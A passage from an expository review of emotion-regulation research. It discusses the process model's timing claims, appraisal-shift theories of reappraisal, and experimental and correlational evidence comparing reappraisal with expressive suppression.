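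A defender of the model can reply that "early" refers to a position in each cycle, not to clock time. At two in the morning Nina is still anxious because she keeps appraising the exam as a threat. If she reinterprets the exam, she changes the next appraisal and so acts before the next round of responses, even though the first round was hours ago. If she hides her anxiety, she acts at the end of each cycle, however soon she starts.

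This reply preserves the prediction that reappraisal should change the whole response and suppression mainly the expression, but not the simpler idea that any emotion is easier to reduce before it has gathered force. Sheppes and Gross, in *Is Timing Everything?*, call that idea the generic timing hypothesis. They propose instead a process-specific timing hypothesis, in which regulation competes with the processes producing the emotion at an earlier or later stage, depending on the strategy. Distraction keeps much of the upsetting information from being processed further, so the strength of the emotion should matter less. To reappraise, Nina has to keep thinking about the exam while she looks for another way to see it, so a strong emotion should interfere more. Reappraisal could therefore be harder when it starts late, even though it still acts on the appraisal.

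The study of daily episodes gives this some support, because reappraisal was more strongly associated with lower negative emotion at the beginning of an episode than at the end. But people may find it easier to reappraise when they are less upset, so the association may not reflect a benefit of starting early.

Defining "early" by cycles also makes the model harder to test. An experimenter can time when Nina starts to reframe, but can't see where one of her cycles ends and the next begins. In practice, "early" comes to mean "acting on the appraisal", so the prediction depends little on timing and mostly on the claim that appraisals drive the rest of the response.

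Repeated cycles also weaken the claim that suppression changes only its target. If Nina looks calm, her friend may stop asking about the exam, which improves the situation itself. She may also notice the strain of keeping a straight face and take it as a sign that she isn't coping. The original prediction applies most clearly to a brief event that the participant can't influence, such as a film clip.

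### Can we separate an emotion from its regulation?

The process model treats regulation as something a person does to an emotion. Barrett, in *Emotion regulation theory of James Gross*, traces this idea to a classical view of emotions as reactions to the world. "Emotion regulation" appeared in four publications in 1990 and 671 in 2005, but Gross and Barrett called it "a wildly popular construct whose scientific existence is in considerable doubt". They argued that whether it exists depends on what one thinks an emotion is, and sorted theories of emotion into four groups.

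| Theory | How an emotion arises | Is regulation separate? | Does acting early or late matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Basic emotion** | Usually, a dedicated brain mechanism produces it | Yes | Yes |
| **Appraisal** | A person evaluates a situation | Partly | Yes |
| **Psychological construction** | General mental processes make sense of bodily sensations | Not as a distinct mechanism | A simple division into early and late explains little |
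| **Social construction** | People follow the roles and rules of their culture | No | No |

Some appraisal theories treat the appraisal as a cause of the emotion, and a person may be able to change that cause. Others treat it as part of the emotion. If Nina's fear of the exam consists partly of seeing it as a threat, her reappraisal replaces part of the fear rather than changing its cause.

Psychological constructionists go further and question whether generating an emotion differs from regulating it. Barrett, Wilson and Barsalou (2014), in *Emotion Regulation as Situated Conceptualizations*, compare the mind's basic processes to flour and salt, which bread needs but which also go into other foods. Nina might at first understand her pounding heart as dread, and a minute later as readiness for the exam. On this view, she is giving meaning to a sensation both times, and we may call the dread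 "generation" and the readiness "regulation" only because the dread came first.

Gross and Barrett suggest that a constructionist could still distinguish generating an emotion from regulating it by how each feels, because people sometimes have a sense of actively changing an emotion. The automatic reappraisal that Gross and John describe would not count as regulation by that test.

On a social constructionist view, a man who holds back tears at a funeral may be caught between two rules, that people cry at funerals and that men don't cry, and neither rule is the emotion or its regulator. von Scheve (2012) links Kappas's claim that emotion and regulation "are one" to the way culture shapes emotions over the long term. By the time Nina worries about an exam, years of schooling have already influenced what she finds worth worrying about.

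Mesquita and Frijda (2011) raise a different objection in *An emotion perspective on emotion regulation*. They accept that the distinction is clear when an experimenter tells people to regulate their emotions, but they see most emotions as responses to events that affect something a person cares about. Each emotion brings a readiness to act, such as an urge to retaliate after a humiliation.

People usually have several concerns at once. In *Impulsive action*, Frijda, Ridderinkhof and Rietveld (2014) describe a person who becomes angry at an unkind spouse but also realises that the anger could hurt someone they love and spoil the evening. The wish to be considerate weakens the urge to attack. One emotional impulse restrains another without a separate controller, and Frijda and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear distinction between processes of emotion and processes of emotion regulation".

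Van Reekum and Johnstone (2018), in *Emotion regulation as a change of goals and priorities*, agree that changing goals can regulate emotion, but add that the goals need not be emotional. Nina, for example, might become less anxious because she gives priority to learning the material. They describe an experiment by Clarke and Johnstone in which participants did a memory task under threat of electric shock. The threat disrupted performance when participants had to remember what had appeared two steps earlier, but not when they had to remember three steps back, which was harder, even though nobody had told them to calm down. The harder task may have left them less attention for the threat, although Van Reekum and Johnstone warn that people can be less distracted by an emotional event and still react to it in other ways.

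Gross, Sheppes and Urry defended the distinction between emotion and regulation in 2011 on the grounds that it is useful in research and many psychologists use it. That shows psychologists find it convenient, but not that the mind contains two kinds of process. The extended model provides a better defence. In this model, emotion and regulation both work by valuation, but they differ in what the person is valuing. When Nina regulates her anxiety about the exam, she is responding to the anxiety rather than to the exam.

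On this definition, the angry spouse is regulating an emotion because they have judged that their anger could do harm. Gross and Frijda could agree about what happened in the marriage and still disagree about what to call it. If affection had replaced the anger without the spouse judging the anger itself, the definition would not count it as regulation. Nor would it count the participants who forgot about the shock because they were busy.

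Many ordinary cases are harder to classify. Nina might think "it's only a test" to calm herself down, or the thought might just occur to her, and if her purpose was unconscious, she can't tell us which. Parkinson, in *Pushing (and Pulling) the Boundaries of Emotion Regulation*, expects such boundary disputes because some forms of regulation closely resemble processes that Gross's definition leaves out. Koole, in *The psychology of emotion regulation*, instead says that emotional sensitivity determines how a response begins and regulation determines how it ends. By that definition, Nina's attempts to calm down at night count as regulation, but it is less clear whether her choice of dinner over the study session does, because it was meant to stop the anxiety from starting.

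The dispute matters less for experiments that compare reappraisal with suppression, because the researcher assigns the instructions and can measure the difference without settling where emotion ends and regulation begins. It matters more for brain imaging. A researcher who expects regulation to have its own circuits may interpret shared activity as one system controlling another, while a constructionist would expect the overlap.

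## What changes in a person's interpretation when they reframe?

Nina's two ways of reframing her exam change different parts of her appraisal. Thinking "it's only a test" makes the exam matter less to her, while remembering harder exams makes her feel better able to cope with one that matters just as much. Since 2019, the psychologist Andero Uusberg, Gross and several colleagues have developed a theory of what such changes have in common.

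### Appraisals as a profile

In this theory, an appraisal consists of several judgements. *Unpacking Reappraisal*, a study based on the theory, names five. *Relevance* is how much the situation matters to a person's goals, and *congruence* is how much it helps or hinders those goals. *Controllability* is how much the person can do about the situation, *accountability* is who or what is responsible for it, and *certainty* is how sure the person is about what is happening or will happen.

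The combination of these judgements, called a profile, influences which emotion the person feels. A serious setback tends to produce anger in people who blame somebody else, shame or guilt in people who blame themselves, and sadness in people who blame nobody and see nothing they can do about it. If the setback is only a possibility, it tends to produce fear. *Associations Between Cognitive Appraisals and Emotions* (Yeo and Ong, 2024) is a meta-analysis of the many studies that have examined these links.

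Reappraisal shifts a person's appraisal profile, and Uusberg and Gross's group distinguish two ways this happens. *Reconstrual* changes what the person takes the facts of the situation to be. *Repurposing* leaves the facts as they are and changes the goals or values the person judges them against.

Suppose Maya applies for a job at an architecture firm and gets a short, polite rejection. She assumes she did badly in the interview and feels ashamed and dejected. She could reconstrue the rejection by recalling that a temporary worker was already doing the job and concluding that the firm probably wanted to keep that person. She wanted the job and still hasn't got it, but she no longer thinks it was her fault. Alternatively, she could go on believing she did badly but repurpose the interview as practice, because she now knows which questions she can't answer and wants to be ready when a better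 job comes up. The ratings below, from 0 to 10, are illustrative.

| Appraisal | At first | After reconstrual | After repurposing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Relevance** to her goals | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| **Congruence** with her goals | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| **Her own responsibility** | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| **Control** over what happens next | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| **Predicted emotion** | Shame and dejection | Disappointment without shame | Hope |

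Subtracting the "at first" column from each of the others gives the shift in each appraisal. The differences are −1, +1, −6 and +3 for the reconstrual, and −2, +6, 0 and +5 for the repurposing. Each set of differences is a vector whose direction shows which appraisals change and whose length shows how much they change overall. Uusberg, Yih and colleagues (2023) call such patterns "appraisal shift profiles" in *Appraisal Shifts During Reappraisal*.

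The direction of a reappraisal matters because the new interpretation can replace one unpleasant emotion with another. If Maya decides that the firm only pretended to consider outsiders, she will stop blaming herself, but she will probably be angry with the firm.

The shift alone doesn't show how Maya produced it. In the table, congruence rises because she judges the interview against a different goal. It could also rise through reconstrual, if she concluded that the firm was about to go bankrupt and she was lucky to have avoided it.

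The theory also suggests that reconstrual should be easier when more explanations fit what the person knows. Maya can explain a two-line rejection in many ways, but she would have few ways to explain one that listed her mistakes in detail. Repurposing should be easier when the event could serve another goal she cares about. Beck's questions about the evidence for a belief mostly invite reconstrual, while Ellis's attack on the word "must" is closer to repurposing because it changes the standard by which the patient judges the event.

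In a later version of the theory, Uusberg, Gross and colleagues add two more distinctions. The first is between weakening an old interpretation and strengthening a new one. Maya might weaken the old one by reminding herself that she doesn't know why the firm rejected her, without settling on another explanation. The second is between reappraising the event and reappraising one's own state of mind. Maya might decide that shame after a rejection is normal and will pass, or give up the goal of never feeling ashamed. Combined with the choice between reconstrual and repurposing, these distinctions give eight kinds of reappraisal (2 × 2 × 2).

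Researchers have begun to compare the two main methods directly. *The Electrocortical Effects of Repurposing and Reconstrual on the Regulation of Disgust* compares them for disgust alone, and Wang, Goldenberg and colleagues compared them in 87 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic in *A multi-country test of brief reappraisal interventions on emotions*.

### Reinterpretation, distancing and other tactics

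Older research mostly divides reappraisal into reinterpretation and distancing. Reinterpretation gives an event a different meaning or outcome. For example, a participant in the picture task might decide that the man on the stretcher will recover. Distancing means viewing the event as a detached observer would, such as a doctor looking at the same photograph.

The two divisions only partly overlap. Reinterpretation in the picture task is usually reconstrual, because a photograph leaves out most of the facts and participants can fill them in as they like. But Maya is repurposing if she reinterprets her rejection as a chance to learn.

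Distancing is harder to classify because it can resemble both repurposing and reconstrual. If Maya imagines looking back on the rejection in ten years' time, she sets aside her present stake in it without changing her mind about why it happened. This resembles repurposing and should make the rejection less relevant to her. She may also begin to see it as one of many rejections in a long career, which resembles reconstrual. Abraham, Powers and McRae (2023), in *Emotional Appraisal, Psychological Distance and Construal Level*, connect distancing to the theory through the influence of psychological distance on appraisals.

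Distancing may also take less effort once a person has learned it. According to the review *Controlling unwanted memories*, people can apply it in much the same way to any situation, whereas they have to work out a new reinterpretation each time. But it doesn't necessarily bring more relief. In *The Role of Cognitive Control in Older Adult Cognitive Reappraisal*, 41 older adults reported less unpleasant feeling when they viewed negative pictures with detachment, and less still when they looked for something positive in them. A possible reason, based on appraisal theory, is that detachment makes a picture matter less, which can bring a person's feelings towards neutral, while a positive interpretation can make the scene seem good.

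People's goals when they reframe also affect the result. In *Unpacking cognitive reappraisal*, McRae, Ciesielski and Gross (2012) randomly assigned participants to respond to something unpleasant by either increasing their positive emotion or decreasing their negative emotion. Those who tried to feel more positive reported a greater increase in positive feeling, but their skin conductance fell less. The smaller fall doesn't necessarily mean that their reappraisal failed, since skin conductance also rises with pleasant excitement.

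McRae and colleagues also sorted participants' descriptions of their reframing by tactic. People who used "reality challenge", questioning whether the event is real, had smaller gains in positive feeling. Deciding that a photograph is staged may make it matter less without giving the viewer anything to be pleased about. However, participants chose their own tactics, so those who found a picture hardest to reframe may have resorted to doubting it. The comparison between the two goals provides stronger evidence because the researchers assigned those at random.

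Other researchers classify reappraisals differently. Herderich identified eight techniques, including normalising, external justification, growth mindset and humour. Maya's thought about the temporary worker would probably count as external justification, and her plan to practise as growth mindset. Such lists describe what people say to themselves, and two techniques may change the same appraisals.

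### From generating a reframe to accepting it

Thinking of a new interpretation doesn't necessarily make a person feel better. Maya might think of the temporary worker at once and still feel ashamed. She has *generated* an alternative meaning, but she may also need to *elaborate* it, for example by recalling how well the temporary worker knew everyone in the office. Finally, she may come to *accept* it as her actual view of what happened.

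Waugh, Vlasenko and McRae (2022), in *What Parts of Reappraisal Make Us Feel Better?*, use the extended process model to describe the steps of reappraisal. After choosing reappraisal as a strategy, a person goes through further valuation cycles in which they generate possible reframes, select one, and implement it by focusing and elaborating on it. Waugh and colleagues expected most of the relief to come from implementation.

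Researchers recruited 106 students and analysed data from 89 of them. They showed the students each unpleasant picture twice, for five seconds each time. During the first viewing, the students thought of ways to reframe the picture but did not focus on any single one. During the second, they chose one and focused on it to make themselves feel better or worse. After each viewing, they rated how positive they felt from 1 to 5.

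Participants who had to generate only positive reframes might think of one quickly and start implementing it early. To leave less spare time for this, on some trials they had to generate both positive and negative reframes. They knew from the start of each trial which kind they would use later.

| What participants did | Positive feeling after first viewing | After second viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Generated positive reframes, used a positive one | 2.50 | 3.06 |
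| Generated both kinds, used a positive one | 2.18 | 2.97 |
| Generated both kinds, used a negative one | 2.22 | 1.49 |
| Just looked at unpleasant pictures | 1.90 | 1.86 |
| Just looked at neutral pictures | 2.96 | 2.97 |

Using a positive reframe improved participants' feelings about unpleasant pictures to the level for neutral ones. Between viewings, their feelings improved by d = 1.36 when they had generated only positive reframes and by d = 1.79 when they had generated both kinds, with d calculated using the standard deviation of the differences.

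The measured effect of generating reframes depends on the comparison, though Waugh and colleagues call it small. When participants generated only positive reframes, they felt 0.60 points better after the first viewing than when they just looked, and 1.20 points better after the second, so half the benefit appeared before they were supposed to implement a reframe. When they generated both positive and negative reframes, 0.28 points of the eventual 1.11-point advantage, or about a quarter, appeared after the first viewing. The researchers prefer this second comparison because it leaves less time for early implementation. But thinking of a negative reframe may make people feel worse, which would hide part of the benefit of thinking of a positive one.

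Waugh and colleagues found the same pattern in a second study, which recruited 130 students and analysed data from 119. They asked half the students to rate how positive they expected to feel in the next several seconds, instead of how they felt now. When a negative reframe was coming, these students gave lower ratings than those who rated their current feelings. They remembered what they would have to do next, so forgetting can't explain why the coming task had so little effect on current feelings.

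Implementation always followed generation in this study, and no group spent the second viewing generating more reframes, so some of the extra benefit may have come from five more seconds of thinking about the picture positively. The instructions also told participants when to try to feel better, so they may have given higher ratings at that point because they thought they were expected to. The study measured only positive feeling, by self-report.

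Other evidence suggests that people don't have to generate a reframe themselves. In one part of *Role of Creativity in the Effectiveness of Cognitive Reappraisal*, participants read reappraisals that the researchers had written, and the more creative ones reduced negative emotion more. Waugh and colleagues also cite evidence that people who can think of more distinct reappraisals are no better at using them to improve how they feel.

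Outside an experiment, people can also abandon a reframe after thinking of it. *Committing to emotion regulation* (2025) examined that decision in three studies, with 52, 58 and 134 participants. According to Popular Science's *You can change your emotions*, written by one of the researchers, participants in the 52-person study could use a reframe they had thought of or distract themselves, and they chose the reframe only about half the time.

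Researchers tested whether people decide to use a reframe based on how good it makes them feel or how plausible it is. In the two smaller studies, participants relied on their feelings when the reframe was positive and on plausibility when it was negative. In the largest study, feelings mattered more than plausibility even when participants had a motive to understand the situation. This suggests that people may pursue a reframe because it is pleasant, whether or not they think it is true.

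These results concern the decision to continue and don't show whether people end up believing the reframe. Therapy researchers measure belief more directly. *Comparing researcher-curated AI-drafted feedback styles for negative automatic thought believability* distinguishes how often a person has a negative thought from how true it seems to them, and uses the second as its main measure. Waugh and colleagues did not separate elaboration from acceptance, so their experiment doesn't show whether Maya has to believe her explanation to feel better or just dwell on it. Belief may also matter less in the picture task than in life, because participants will never find out what happened to the man on the stretcher, while Maya might meet someone from the firm.

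### Do shifts in appraisal account for the change in feeling?

If the theory is right, people whose appraisals shift more should feel a larger change in emotion, and the kind of shift should match the kind of change. In *Unpacking Reappraisal*, 510 people read four illustrated stories designed to produce feelings that were pleasant or unpleasant and calm or intense. They rated their feelings and appraisals before and after reappraising each story. Changes in positive and negative feeling were associated with shifts in congruence, while changes in activation, or how stirred up people felt, were associated with shifts in relevance and controllability. Some shifts appeared across the stories and others in only one.

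Krajuškina, Naar and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just for Tough Times*, tested positive goal reappraisal, which is any reappraisal aimed at increasing positive feeling, whether through reconstrual or repurposing. In their first study, 158 people viewed negative, neutral and positive pictures with and without reappraising them, and rated their feelings and appraisals. In the second, 70 people did the same task while the researchers recorded their facial muscle activity and brain waves.

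Reappraising negative, neutral and positive pictures increased positive feeling and reduced negative feeling. These effects were associated mainly with shifts in how people appraised congruence and relevance, and they involved more kinds of appraisal for neutral and positive pictures than for negative ones. The late positive potential increased during reappraisal for all three kinds of picture, even though people felt better.

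*Sometimes Less Is More* reports on two samples of the same sizes, probably the same people. Participants' appraisals varied less from picture to picture when they reappraised, and those with a larger drop in variation also felt better. People may be reusing a few helpful interpretations. Maya, for example, might treat every disappointment as practice, so she wouldn't have to find a new interpretation each time.

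To ask how much of an effect passes through an appraisal, researchers use mediation analysis. Suppose that an instruction to reappraise improves people's feelings by 1.0 point and raises their congruence ratings by 2 points. Suppose also that, among people with the same instruction, each extra point of congruence goes with feeling 0.3 points better. The calculation is

indirect effect = 2 × 0.3 = 0.6

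direct effect = 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4

In this invented example, the shift in congruence statistically accounts for 60 per cent of the improvement. The remaining 40 per cent might come from other appraisals, distraction or measurement error. If congruence had not changed, or had changed without any link to feeling, the mediation analysis would have found an indirect effect of zero, which would have been evidence against the theory.

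A correlation between shifts in appraisal and improvements in feeling doesn't establish that the shifts caused the improvements. The experimenter can randomly assign the instruction to reframe, but not how far each person's appraisals shift. If a friend's phone call cheers someone up after a rejection, they might then rate the rejection as less harmful to their goals, in which case the feeling would have changed the appraisal. Participants might also raise both ratings because they think the experimenter expects it (a demand effect), without any real change in appraisal or feeling. The two questions may also be too similar, since "is this good for you?" and "how good do you feel?" are hard to answer independently.

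The pattern in *Unpacking Reappraisal* is harder to attribute to a general wish to please, because activation was associated with different appraisals than positive and negative feeling were. But participants may share the everyday belief that important events are exciting and harmful ones unpleasant, and answer accordingly. A stronger test would randomly assign people to change one appraisal at a time. If Maya's theory of the temporary worker relieves shame by removing blame, then people told to reconsider only who was responsible should feel less ashamed, even if they still consider the rejection just as important and harmful.

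## How do the effects of reappraisal differ from those of suppression?

The process model predicts that reappraisal weakens the whole emotional response, while suppression hides it and puts extra strain on the body. In 1998, Gross tested both predictions in one experiment, which became the standard evidence for preferring reappraisal.

### The amputation film

Gross showed three short silent films to 120 students, half of them women. The first was an abstract display. The second showed the treatment of burn victims, and everyone just watched it so that he could check that the groups reacted alike before he gave them different instructions. The third was a 64-second close-up of an arm amputation.

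Before the third film, Gross randomly assigned the students to three groups of 40. One group just watched. The reappraisal group tried to watch with detachment, thinking about the technical side of the operation so that they would feel nothing. The suppression group tried to behave so that an observer could not tell they were feeling anything. The reappraisal instruction called for distancing and gave no new information about the film, so it was closer to Steptoe and Vögele's analytic instruction than to Lazarus's soundtracks.

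Students rated their disgust and 15 other emotions from 0 to 8. Four coders who didn't know the students' instructions scored their faces and movements from video. Sensors measured heart rate, bodily movement and three signs of sympathetic activity, including the finger pulse, which is how much blood flows into the finger with each heartbeat. The finger pulse shrinks when the sympathetic nervous system narrows the blood vessels. The table shows average changes from a resting period before the instructions.

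| | Reappraisal | Just watching | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Visible disgust, during the film** | +0.82 | +2.30 | +0.35 |
| **Skin conductance, during the film** | +0.13 | +0.34 | +0.79 |
| **Finger pulse, during the film** | −2.70 | −3.25 | −6.08 |
| **Finger pulse, during the instructions** | −2.26 | −0.13 | −4.13 |

Both strategies greatly reduced visible disgust. Students who suppressed reported feeling about as much disgust as those who just watched, while students who reappraised reported less, by about half a standard deviation (d ≈ 0.5, calculated from the published test). Gross replaced seven other students who had asked to stop the film, none of whom were in the reappraisal group. The comparison therefore leaves out some of the most upset people in the other two groups and may slightly understate the benefit of reappraisal. But the reappraisal instruction asked students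 to feel nothing, so a demand effect could have lowered their ratings.

The physical results only partly matched the model. Suppression raised all three signs of sympathetic activity, as Gross had predicted. Reappraisal should have lowered them, but the students who reappraised did not differ significantly from those who just watched the film. Neither strategy produced the predicted fall in heart rate. Gross suggested that reappraisal may not affect the body, or that the film was too powerful for it to do so.

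The experiment could also have missed a small calming effect. The difference in skin conductance between reappraising and watching had a d of about 0.2, but an experiment with 40 people per group has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if d is at least 0.63. Later summaries made the result sound better than it was. The review *Cognitive reappraisal and expressive suppression strategies role in the emotion regulation* says that reappraisal reduces negative emotion "without any increase in physiological activation". That is true of this experiment, but the model had predicted a decrease.

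The last row of the table also complicates the result for suppression. The gap in finger pulse between suppressing and watching was 4.0 units during the instructions, before participants had anything to hide, and 2.8 units during the film. The gap in skin conductance also narrowed during the film, but the gap in finger temperature widened. Gross thought that both regulation groups were bracing themselves for the task. If so, some of the physical effects of suppression may come from preparing for a difficult task rather than from holding back an expression.

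### Sadness, amusement and a neutral film

An earlier experiment helps separate these two explanations. In *Hiding feelings*, Gross and Levenson (1997) showed 180 women sad, neutral and amusing films. Half the women hid their reactions and half just watched. If the effort of keeping still were enough to arouse the body, suppression should have raised sympathetic activity during all three films.

Suppression changed the women's physical responses only during the sad and amusing films. The neutral film produced little emotion, but the women still bit their lips and yawned, and those told to suppress their reactions did so less. Even so, their physical responses were no different from those of the women who just watched. Gross concluded that the physical effects arise when someone has an urge to express an emotion and tries to block it. But the women may also have found it easier to keep a straight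 face during a dull film, so the result doesn't completely rule out effort as the cause.

A 1976 experiment by Lanzetta and colleagues doesn't fit this explanation well. People who hid their reactions while waiting for a painful shock had weaker physiological responses rather than stronger ones. Gross suggests that hiding pain may differ from hiding emotion. But people waiting for a shock are usually afraid, so they were probably hiding emotion too.

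Suppression also affected positive and negative feelings differently. It reduced the amusement that women reported, even during the sad film, which had a few amusing moments, but it did not reduce their sadness. Someone who hides all their emotions may therefore lose some pleasure without feeling any less distress. The facial feedback hypothesis could explain the loss of amusement, since people who can't smile may find things less funny, but it does not explain why keeping a blank face does not reduce sadness or disgust.

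### Effects on memory

Someone suppressing an emotion has to keep monitoring their facial expression, which could distract them from what is going on. Jane Richards and Gross tested this in three studies published in 2000, which Gross describes in his later review.

In the first study, participants watched a film clip in which a husband confesses to an affair, the couple fight and their child begins to cry. Half of them hid their reactions. Everyone then took a surprise test on details they had seen and heard. Those who had suppressed their reactions remembered less and were less confident in their answers.

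The second study added reappraisal. Participants saw slides and received information about each one. One group suppressed, another viewed the slides with the detached interest of a medical professional, and a third just watched. Suppression made people worse at writing down the information that went with each slide, but did not reliably affect their ability to pick out the slide from four photographs. Reappraisal did not affect memory for the information. Gross suggests that people who suppress give themselves silent instructions, such as "I need to keep my face still", which compete with other words.

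Suppression impaired memory as much for mildly unpleasant slides as for very unpleasant ones. In *Hiding feelings*, however, its physical effects disappeared when the film was neutral. Suppression may therefore impair memory because people monitor themselves, and affect the body because they hold back an urge.

In the third study, 76 people filled in the Emotion Regulation Questionnaire and kept a diary of emotional events. Those with higher suppression scores later recalled fewer of the events (a correlation of −0.27), while reappraisal scores had almost no relation to recall (0.05).

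Reappraisal can also impair memory. In *The effect of cognitive reappraisal and expression suppression on sadness*, both strategies made participants worse at recognising sad pictures, though suppression did more harm. The suppression result differs from the earlier finding that suppression spared memory for images. It is safer to conclude that suppression tends to disrupt memory more, and that the size and kind of loss depend on the task.

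### Effects on a conversation partner

People hide their feelings mainly because other people are present, and studies in which participants watch a film alone leave this out. In *The social consequences of expressive suppression*, Butler, Egloff and colleagues (2003) had pairs of unacquainted women watch an upsetting film and then discuss it. In their first study, they secretly asked one woman in each pair to suppress, reappraise or behave naturally.

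Only suppression disrupted the conversation. It also led to a larger rise in blood pressure in the suppressor's partner, who didn't know about the instruction. Partners of women who reappraised had about the same blood pressure as partners of those who behaved naturally. In a second study, suppression raised blood pressure in both women, reduced rapport and made them less likely to form a relationship. It also made the suppressors feel worse, which it had not done in the amputation experiment.

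The researchers expected people who suppressed their emotions to show less warmth and to respond less to what their partner said. Both would give the partner less support after an upsetting film, but the experiment could not show which mattered more. If the problem is responding less, someone who hides their distress but keeps listening and nodding might do little harm.

Later evidence suggests that the physical effect on partners is not reliable. A similar conversation study by Butler and colleagues in 2014, described in *Chapter 14* of an online textbook on emotion, found no physiological differences between the groups. The secret instruction may also make suppression unusually awkward. When people suppressed their feelings with a romantic partner without being asked to, they reported a poorer conversation and less connection, but their partners mostly did not. Neither person's physiological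 responses were related to the suppression.

### People who habitually use each strategy

Gross and John developed the Emotion Regulation Questionnaire partly to study long-term patterns that an hour-long experiment can't show, such as what happens to someone who hides their feelings for years. They gave its ten statements to 1,483 students in four samples. Scores on the reappraisal and suppression scales were fairly stable over three months, with a correlation of 0.69 between the first and second testing for each scale.

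Reappraisal and suppression scores were almost unrelated (an average correlation of −0.01), so a person can use both often, both rarely, or one more than the other. Men reported more suppression than women (d = 0.47) but about the same amount of reappraisal.

Gross and John then compared these scores with measures of mood, relationships and well-being. The numbers below are standardised coefficients. The first means that, among people with the same suppression score, those who score one standard deviation higher on reappraisal tend to score 0.42 standard deviations higher on positive mood.

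| | Reappraisal | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive mood** | 0.42 | −0.33 |
| **Negative mood** | −0.51 | 0.39 |
| **Satisfaction with life** | 0.30 | −0.34 |
| **Depressive symptoms** (three scales) | −0.23 to −0.29 | 0.23 to 0.27 |
| **Emotional support from others** | 0.02 | −0.48 |
| **Close relationships, rated by peers** | 0.26 | −0.25 |
| **Likeability, rated by peers** | 0.37 | −0.18 |

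All of these are statistically significant except the links between reappraisal and emotional support and between suppression and likeability. The mood results are imprecise because they come from only 49 students. For example, the 0.42 for positive mood is compatible with anything from about 0.16 to 0.63.

The peer ratings are valuable because they don't depend on people's own accounts of themselves. Peers noticed suppression more easily than reappraisal. Their ratings of how much someone hid their emotions correlated 0.53 with that person's own suppression score, while the equivalent correlation for reappraisal was 0.24. Yet peers reported that habitual suppressors showed no less negative emotion than other people. Gross and John attribute this to suppressors having more negative emotion to hide.

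These figures do not show that either strategy caused the outcome, and Gross and John say that their studies do not address causal claims. Suppose Leila works for a manager who punishes anyone who complains. The job makes her unhappy and also makes her hide her anger all day. Her colleague Tom has become depressed and hides it because he expects nobody to sympathise, so his low mood causes the suppression. A third colleague has a happy temperament, which makes it easy to see the bright side. All three fit the pattern in the table, even if changing strategy would make no difference to how any of them feels.

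Gross and John tested whether feeling inauthentic explains the link between suppression and negative mood. Suppressors often reported feeling inauthentic, and when the researchers adjusted for this, the link almost disappeared. They took this to mean that suppression makes people feel false, which makes them unhappy. However, the result would be the same if people who already felt false and unhappy were more inclined to hide their emotions.

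The wording of the questionnaire may also favour reappraisal. One of its six reappraisal items asks whether people think about stressful situations "in a way that helps me stay calm". Someone who often tries to reframe but rarely succeeds would have to disagree, and so would get a lower score for habitual reappraisal. People who reappraise more would then seem calmer. High scorers also don't reliably do better on laboratory tasks or show distinctive brain activity.

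*Emotion-regulation strategies across psychopathology* (2010) combined 114 studies of how people usually handle their emotions and their symptoms of anxiety, depression, eating disorders and substance use. Frequent suppression was more strongly related to symptoms than infrequent reappraisal was. A clinician may therefore learn more from a person's tendency to hide feelings than from their tendency to reframe situations, though these are again correlations.

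### Combining the experiments

*Dealing with feeling* (Webb, Miles and Sheeran, 2012) estimated average effects by combining 306 comparisons, most of them between a regulation strategy and a control condition. *Chapter 14* gives the results for three of the process model's families. A negative d means that the strategy moved the response in the direction opposite to the one intended.

| Family | Feeling | Physiology | Behaviour |
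|---|---|---|---|
| **Attentional deployment** (includes distraction) | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| **Cognitive change** (includes reappraisal) | 0.45 | No significant effect | 0.55 |
| **Response modulation** (includes suppression) | No significant effect | −0.19 | 0.90 |

These results closely match those of the amputation experiment. Cognitive change improved feelings and behaviour but not physical responses. Response modulation had a large effect on behaviour and none on feelings, and it slightly worsened physical responses.

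Strategies within these families vary widely in how well they work. Averaged over all types of outcome, reappraising the event had an effect of d = 0.36, and taking another perspective, such as a detached observer's, had an effect of 0.45. Reappraising the emotion itself, for example by telling oneself that it is normal to be upset, had a smaller effect of 0.23. Distraction had an effect of 0.27, but the average for its family is lower because it includes concentrating on the emotion or its causes, which made things worse.

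Averaged over all outcomes, hiding the expression of an emotion had an effect size of 0.32, almost as large as the 0.36 for reappraising the event. Trying not to feel the emotion (−0.04) or not to think about its cause (−0.12) did not help. The similar averages for reappraisal and hiding expression don't mean that the two bring similar relief, because many studies of suppression measured expression, which it is meant to change. The overall average is therefore of little use to someone who wants to feel better, or to someone who only needs to hide an emotion during a meeting.

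Estimates also depend on which studies researchers include. Hemenover and Augustine (2009), in *On the relative effectiveness of affect regulation strategies*, had estimated reappraisal's effect on feelings at d = 0.65, well above the 0.45 for cognitive change. The two teams later disagreed in print, partly about which studies to include. For physical responses, a later meta-analysis by Zaehringer and colleagues also found only small average effects on autonomic measures.

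In more recent experiments, reappraisal generally still changes feelings more than suppression does, but the difference can be small. In *Effects of Differential Strategies of Emotion Regulation*, 30 participants rated pictures as less arousing when they reappraised than when they just looked. Ratings during suppression did not differ significantly from those in either of the other conditions. In *The influence of emotion regulation on convergent thinking under different cognitive loads*, both strategies made people feel better than free viewing did, and reappraisal helped more. The early claim that suppression does not reduce negative feelings may therefore be too strong, at least for feelings evoked by pictures.

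### When hiding feelings costs less

Much of the evidence against suppression comes from studies of American students, and Americans differ in how they view emotional restraint. People who consider it dishonest may hide their feelings mainly to protect themselves, while people raised to see it as considerate may do so to keep a conversation pleasant, and stay just as attentive to the other person.

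Butler, Lee and Gross (2007), in *Emotion regulation and culture*, tested whether cultural values change the effects of suppression. Among Americans who held Western European values, those who habitually suppressed had more self-protective goals and more negative emotion. The researchers then ran another conversation experiment with women who held either these values or a combination of European and Asian ones. When women with European values suppressed, they became less responsive, and their partners saw them more negatively and were more hostile. These effects were smaller when the suppressors held both sets of values, and the researchers traced the difference to how responsive the women remained.

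This finding helps answer the question the 2003 experiments left open. If responsive suppressors do less social harm, much of the damage probably comes from withdrawing from the other person rather than from hiding the emotion. But participants' values were not randomly assigned, so the groups may have differed in other ways, including how much practice they had at hiding feelings without seeming cold.

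The result seems to conflict with Gross and John's study. They found that Asian American, African American and Latino students suppressed more than European American students, but ethnicity did not consistently change how suppression related to well-being or relationships. This may be because ethnicity is a crude stand-in for values, which the 2007 study measured directly. Two Asian American students can disagree about whether it is polite to hide irritation. Values may also matter more for a conversation with a stranger than for well-being over the years.

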